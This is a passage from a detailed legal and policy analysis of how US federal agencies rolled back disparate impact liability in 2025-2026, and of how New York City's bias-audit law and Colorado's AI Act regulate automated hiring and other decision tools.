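The EEOC was among the first to comply. In September 2025 it told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. On 4 June 2026 its chair, Andrea Lucas, signed an enforcement plan that drops the theory from investigations and rules out EEOC lawsuits based on it, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). This policy governs the agency's own work, and a later commission could reverse it. Workers must still file a charge with the EEOC before they sue under Title VII, but they may sue on their own once the agency closes the charge.

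They go without an investigator who can subpoena an employer's records, which is a considerable loss when the evidence is a database of scores. The EEOC's commissioners can also open a charge themselves, which matters for software because applicants often don't know that a tool scored them. The commission has since voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the vote only starts the process, and employers must file the reports until a final rule changes the requirement.

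The Justice Department's rule of December 2025 had more immediate legal force. It deleted disparate impact from the department's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The disparate impact standard appeared only in the regulations, not in Title VI itself, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue to enforce those regulations. Once an agency deletes its regulation, nobody can bring the claim. Each agency has its own regulation for the programmes it funds, and others have followed the Justice Department. The Transportation Department acted in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC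 News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the health department. Title VI therefore no longer offers a remedy when a hospital's software unintentionally disadvantages Black patients.

HUD has gone less far. On 14 January 2026 it proposed deleting its regulation on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, reasoning that courts, "not a Federal agency", should interpret that liability, according to the state housing agencies' association NCSHA. The rule was still a proposal when Lehman wrote about it in late April, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The ACLU (2026) opposed it as one of a series of attacks on civil rights protections in housing. Plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims without the regulation, because *Inclusive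 Communities* held that the Act itself allows them. But they would lose the only nationwide statement of who has to prove what, and courts that already disagree about causation would probably disagree more. HUD has already changed its enforcement. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the department now gives priority to intentional discrimination and has revoked earlier guidance.

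Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no longer recognised the effects test, the name lenders and regulators use for disparate impact. The Act was always the weakest basis for disparate impact claims of the three statutes. It forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, but it has no counterpart to section 703(k) and lacks the "otherwise make unavailable" wording that helped persuade the Supreme Court to allow disparate impact claims in housing. The effects test came from committee reports of the 1970s that cited *Griggs*, and from the regulation that the CFPB has now changed.

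The Act also protects a creditor that relies in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender can therefore cite the new rule in its defense against a private plaintiff, which an employer cannot do with the EEOC's enforcement plan. Someone refused a mortgage can still turn to the Fair Housing Act, but federal law offers no such alternative to someone whom a model turns down for a car loan or a credit card.

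### The argument that disparate impact is unconstitutional

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, is the reply. The office, which advises the executive branch on law, found that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It did not strike at the statute, which it read narrowly in order to save it. The reasoning runs as follows:

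1. On the EEOC's reading, an employer is liable for unequal effects alone, whatever it intended.
2. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to even out the results.
3. The government may not press others to discriminate by race when the Constitution forbids it to do so itself. Liability that creates this pressure denies equal protection.

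The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The Supreme Court decided the case under Title VII and declined to say whether fear of disparate impact liability could ever justify such a step under the Constitution. Justice Scalia joined the decision but wrote in a solo concurrence that it only postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to answer that question. He thought the law placed "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers judge their policies by racial outcomes. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court held that a provision of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Employer Handbook notes that nobody has tested this argument from voting law in an employment case.

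The Office of Legal Counsel derives three limits from these premises. First, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements count as job related unless shown otherwise. Second, the plaintiff must tie the disparity to a specific practice from the first complaint onward. Third, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost or burden, and loses if that is reasonably debatable. A model that reproduces supervisors' biased ratings would probably pass under the first limit, since predicting ratings is "helpful". The third limit would hurt plaintiffs less if they can show an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, though the employer could still argue about the cost of switching.

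Under section 703(k), a disparity is only the first of three steps and the employer can still justify its practice, so the claim that employers are liable for effects alone does not fit the statute. The office answers that the guidelines make justification hopelessly burdensome, citing 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. That complaint is fair, but it is a reason to simplify the guidelines rather than to make the defence almost automatic.

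Congress chose to make disparate impact liability independent of intent. Section 703(k) does not require a plaintiff in a disparate impact case to prove intent, and it treats intentional discrimination as a separate claim, to which business necessity is no defence. The 1991 Act also allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but expressly excludes them for disparate impact. These distinctions would make little sense if disparate impact were only a way of proving intent.

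The office can point to at least one real case of an employer responding to the pressure to decide by race, New Haven, but the city lost. Title VII prohibits that response as disparate treatment, bans race-adjusted scores and, by its terms, does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. A quota would not reliably protect an employer either, because under *Connecticut v. Teal* a rejected candidate can challenge a test even if the final workforce is balanced. It is safer to check that the test measures ability to do the job, or to replace it. Some employers may still balance their numbers quietly, and lawsuits would seldom expose them. The office cites judges and law professors on how common this is, but offers no data about employers' behaviour.

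The constitutional step is harder to answer with confidence. The office itself insists that disparate impact protects majority and minority groups alike, and Burrows likewise defends the law as protecting qualified workers of all backgrounds. An employer that replaces a bad test applies the new one to everybody. The office replies that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. *Inclusive Communities* supports the opposite view. The majority considered the same worry about quotas but kept disparate impact, with limits, and wrote that mere awareness of race does not doom a race-neutral effort to deal with a city's problems. It also said disparate impact can counteract "unconscious prejudices", which are not intentions. Still, *Callais* suggests that the present Court might be willing to narrow the doctrine, and Scalia's question remains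 open.

Even a judge who shares the constitutional worry can adopt a narrower reading only if the text permits it, and the opinion is weakest on the text. The statute makes the employer prove that a test is job related, so presuming that tests are job related reverses the burden of proof. The presumption would cover diploma requirements and aptitude tests, both of which the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must match on cost, although Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion that only four justices had joined. Scalia, too, had considered treating disparate impact as a tool for finding hidden intent, but he doubted that the provisions could be described that way because they give no defence to an employer that acted in good faith.

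The opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It expressly does not address age claims, so it does not help Workday against the age-discrimination collective action. The opinion has affected the EEOC's own guidelines. The commission rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, and it plans to rescind the selection guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule in two separate rulemakings, as Seyfarth explains. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The published agenda projected a final rule on the interpretive parts for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. The selection guidelines therefore appear to remain in effect. The Labor and Justice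 Departments adopted the same text in 1978, and the EEOC says its rescission would not change how other agencies apply it.

### Who can still act

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, but they will have to find their own lawyers, experts and data. Plaintiffs in housing cases can sue without going to an agency first. Defendants will certainly cite the Office of Legal Counsel's arguments, but judges no longer owe deference to an agency's reading of a statute and may or may not be persuaded.

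Credit is different because the agency's rule is itself an obstacle to plaintiffs. Two lawsuits filed in 2026 challenge the rule. The court in each case will have to decide for itself what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means, and the challengers must rely more on the Act's purpose and history than on its wording. If they win, the good-faith defence would still protect lenders for their actions while the rule was in force, so the main beneficiaries would be future applicants.

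On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will continue to enforce them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) lists housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare among the subjects covered. The guidance creates no new duties, but many states have their own disparate impact provisions, which the federal reversal leaves in place.

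Executive order 14281 told the US Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability. This would be difficult in employment, because Title VII leaves state discrimination law standing unless the state law requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. The federal government would have to persuade a court that disparate impact liability makes employers discriminate by race.

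## New York City's bias audits and Colorado's AI Act

Title VII is mainly used after a tool has already screened people out, whereas New York City and Colorado tried to make companies examine their tools first. New York's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish an independent audit of their hiring software. Colorado's 2024 Act would have gone further by imposing a duty of care in eight fields, from hiring to insurance, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect.

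### Which hiring tools New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion in screening applicants or candidates for promotion. It does not cover spreadsheets, junk mail filters, or decisions about pay or dismissal.

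The statute does not explain how much assistance is substantial. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, answered that question narrowly. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

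An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and a work sample and a recruiter's opinion 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same software but weights all three equally does not, although a score worth a third of the decision would substantially assist it in any ordinary sense. An employer that lets software discard applicants before a recruiter sees them has less room to argue that it is exempt, because at that stage it relies on the output alone. But many recruiters look at a rating next to a résumé without recording how much it influenced them, and their employers then largely decide for themselves whether the law applies.

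### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own ratio.

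Many tools only score people, and the employer makes the selection. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the whole sample's median. If 220 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women score above the median, the rates are 55% and 45%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82.

The median is a poor guide to outcomes when an employer is more selective. If the employer interviews only the 80 highest scorers, 56 men and 24 women, it interviews 14% of the men and 6% of the women. The ratio is then 0.43, but the audit still reports 0.82. The rule does not require the auditor to test the cutoff the employer uses.

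Neither figure would stop the employer from using the tool, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. The rule's sample audit, of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the rule attaches no consequence to it. The example includes only twelve Asian women, so the ratio would mean little in any case. A rejected applicant could still use a published ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit, since Local Law 144 leaves existing rights to sue intact.

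The required categories leave out age and disability, so even a fully compliant audit would have given Derek Mobley no information about two of his three claims against Workday. The city took its categories from the annual workforce report that the EEOC has proposed to end. If the EEOC ends the report, the city may have to rewrite its definition, because the statute refers to categories that employers are "required" to report.

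The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation "if available". Under the rule, Local Law 144 does not oblige any employer to provide an alternative, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision when it describes it as a right to opt out.

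The penalty under New York City's law is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### What researchers and the state comptroller found

Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

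These figures do not give a rate of violations. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or might have posted an audit that the students missed. An outsider cannot tell which of these is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students never submitted applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email.

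Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which is suspiciously few. People who work in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market violate that rule, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit may save an employer money. The penalty for a year's violation, at $1,500 a day, is at most $547,500, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination suit in which the plaintiff could use the audit as evidence. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

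Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because an audit that follows the city's specimen lists 23 ratios, many of them for small groups, and one low ratio is enough to count it in the 53%. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. All of them came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

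Missing data is a bigger problem for anyone using the audits. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the most selected group, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 30% (45 of 150) to 63% (95 of 150), and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

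Some audits used little or no data from the employer that posted them. The rule lets an employer rely on an audit of pooled records even if it contributed only a small part of them, and readers usually could not tell how much it had contributed. When records are too scarce, the auditor may use test data instead. One set of test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats people.

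The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. These concerned the quality and independence of the audits, the data behind them and their public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that sells such audits. No tribunal has ruled on any of these potential violations. The sample also excludes companies that posted no audits, which would have the more serious violations.

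In June 2025 the agency's commissioner told the city council that the agency had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The low number of complaints is fairly weak evidence of compliance, because the comptroller found that city operators misrouted 75% of test calls about hiring tools and that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

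DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one has complained about, although the statute does not require a complaint before enforcement. That may change under Sam Levine, a former FTC official who became commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff that has made algorithmic decision-making one of its priorities. So far the city does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144. In August 2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed only the 2023 rule. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) merely orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

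### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered any AI system that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Coverage did not depend on how much weight an employer said it gave a score relative to other criteria. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of such a system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavouring people because of a protected trait. The protected traits included limited proficiency in English, as well as age and disability, which New York had left out.

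Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer had to give its customers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and intended uses. A deployer had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and record the deployer's steps to reduce it. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these duties.

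A company that met the specific requirements of Colorado's AI Act was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence. Only the attorney general could bring a case under the Act, so a person rejected by an AI system could not sue under it.

Colorado's AI Act imposed a duty of care, which depends on what a company did, while disparate impact liability starts from what its practice caused. Under Title VII, an employer that tests its hiring tool every month must still justify any disparate impact the tool causes, because diligence is no defence. Under Colorado's Act, an employer that found a gap between groups, investigated it and took sensible steps to reduce it could have met its duty even if some of the gap remained. An employer that never checked could have breached the duty even if its tool later turned out to be job related.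 The breach would not have depended on an injured person discovering the problem first.

### Why the Act never took effect

When Governor Polis signed the bill, he objected in a statement that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. His objection was somewhat overstated, since Title VII had covered unintentional discrimination since *Griggs*. The Act's definition also covered only "unlawful" impact, so a company could not breach its duty merely because outcomes differed between groups.

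Technology companies and business groups had more practical complaints. They said the assessments would be too expensive for start-ups, developers could not foresee everything their customers might do, and companies would face a different law in every state. The Act partly dealt with the complaint about unforeseen uses by limiting a developer's duty to the intended and contracted uses of its system. Lawmakers failed to agree on a rewrite in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they only moved the starting date to 30 June 2026.

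In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's in the order, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and states with laws the administration considered onerous could lose some broadband funding. Colorado's Act would remain law unless the state changed it or a court struck it down.

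In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in federal court, arguing among other things that it was unconstitutionally vague. A law is void for vagueness if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. The Act's "reasonable care" standard alone is hard to attack as vague, because courts have applied the same standard in negligence cases for generations. The definition of algorithmic discrimination was easier to attack. It depended on other laws to determine which impacts were unlawful, and for a trait such as limited English proficiency, a company would have struggled to find a clear answer. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side and argued that the Act denied equal protection because it pressed companies to avoid unequal effects while exempting efforts to increase diversity. The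 legislature replaced the Act before the court could rule on either argument.

Supporters, including the Act's Senate sponsor Robert Rodriguez and consumer and labour groups, argued that existing discrimination law is of little use to people who do not know that an algorithm judged them. A company that has to assess its system creates a record, and may fix a problem before the system rejects thousands of people. But Colorado's deployers would have given their assessments to the attorney general on request, not to the public, so rejected applicants would have depended on that office to act.

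### What replaced it

Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the earlier Act's distinction between developers and deployers, its focus on consequential decisions, and enforcement by the attorney general. It also keeps most of the disclosures and rights that the earlier Act would have given individuals. Deployers must disclose that they use an automated system, explain its role after an adverse decision, and give people a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The new law drops the term algorithmic discrimination, the duty of reasonable care and its accompanying presumption, and the compulsory impact assessments.

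Under the new law, a rejected applicant will learn that software played a part in the decision, but not whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, and no company has to find that out. The explanation may still help someone who sues under Title VII or Colorado's civil rights statute, because it identifies the practice to challenge. Its value will depend partly on the attorney general's rules under the law, since an explanation that mentions only "an automated assessment" would be of little use.

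### Effects and intent in other states

Other states have mostly amended or interpreted their discrimination laws instead of creating a separate duty for AI. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The Illinois statute covers AI that "has the effect" of discriminating, so a worker need not prove intent. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a disparate impact rule in December 2025 that applies to automated hiring tools as well as older practices. By contrast, Texas's AI statute, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A Texas employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.73 would not violate that statute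 on the ratio alone, though Title VII would still apply. Connecticut's 2026 law is narrower and prevents an employer from defending itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool.
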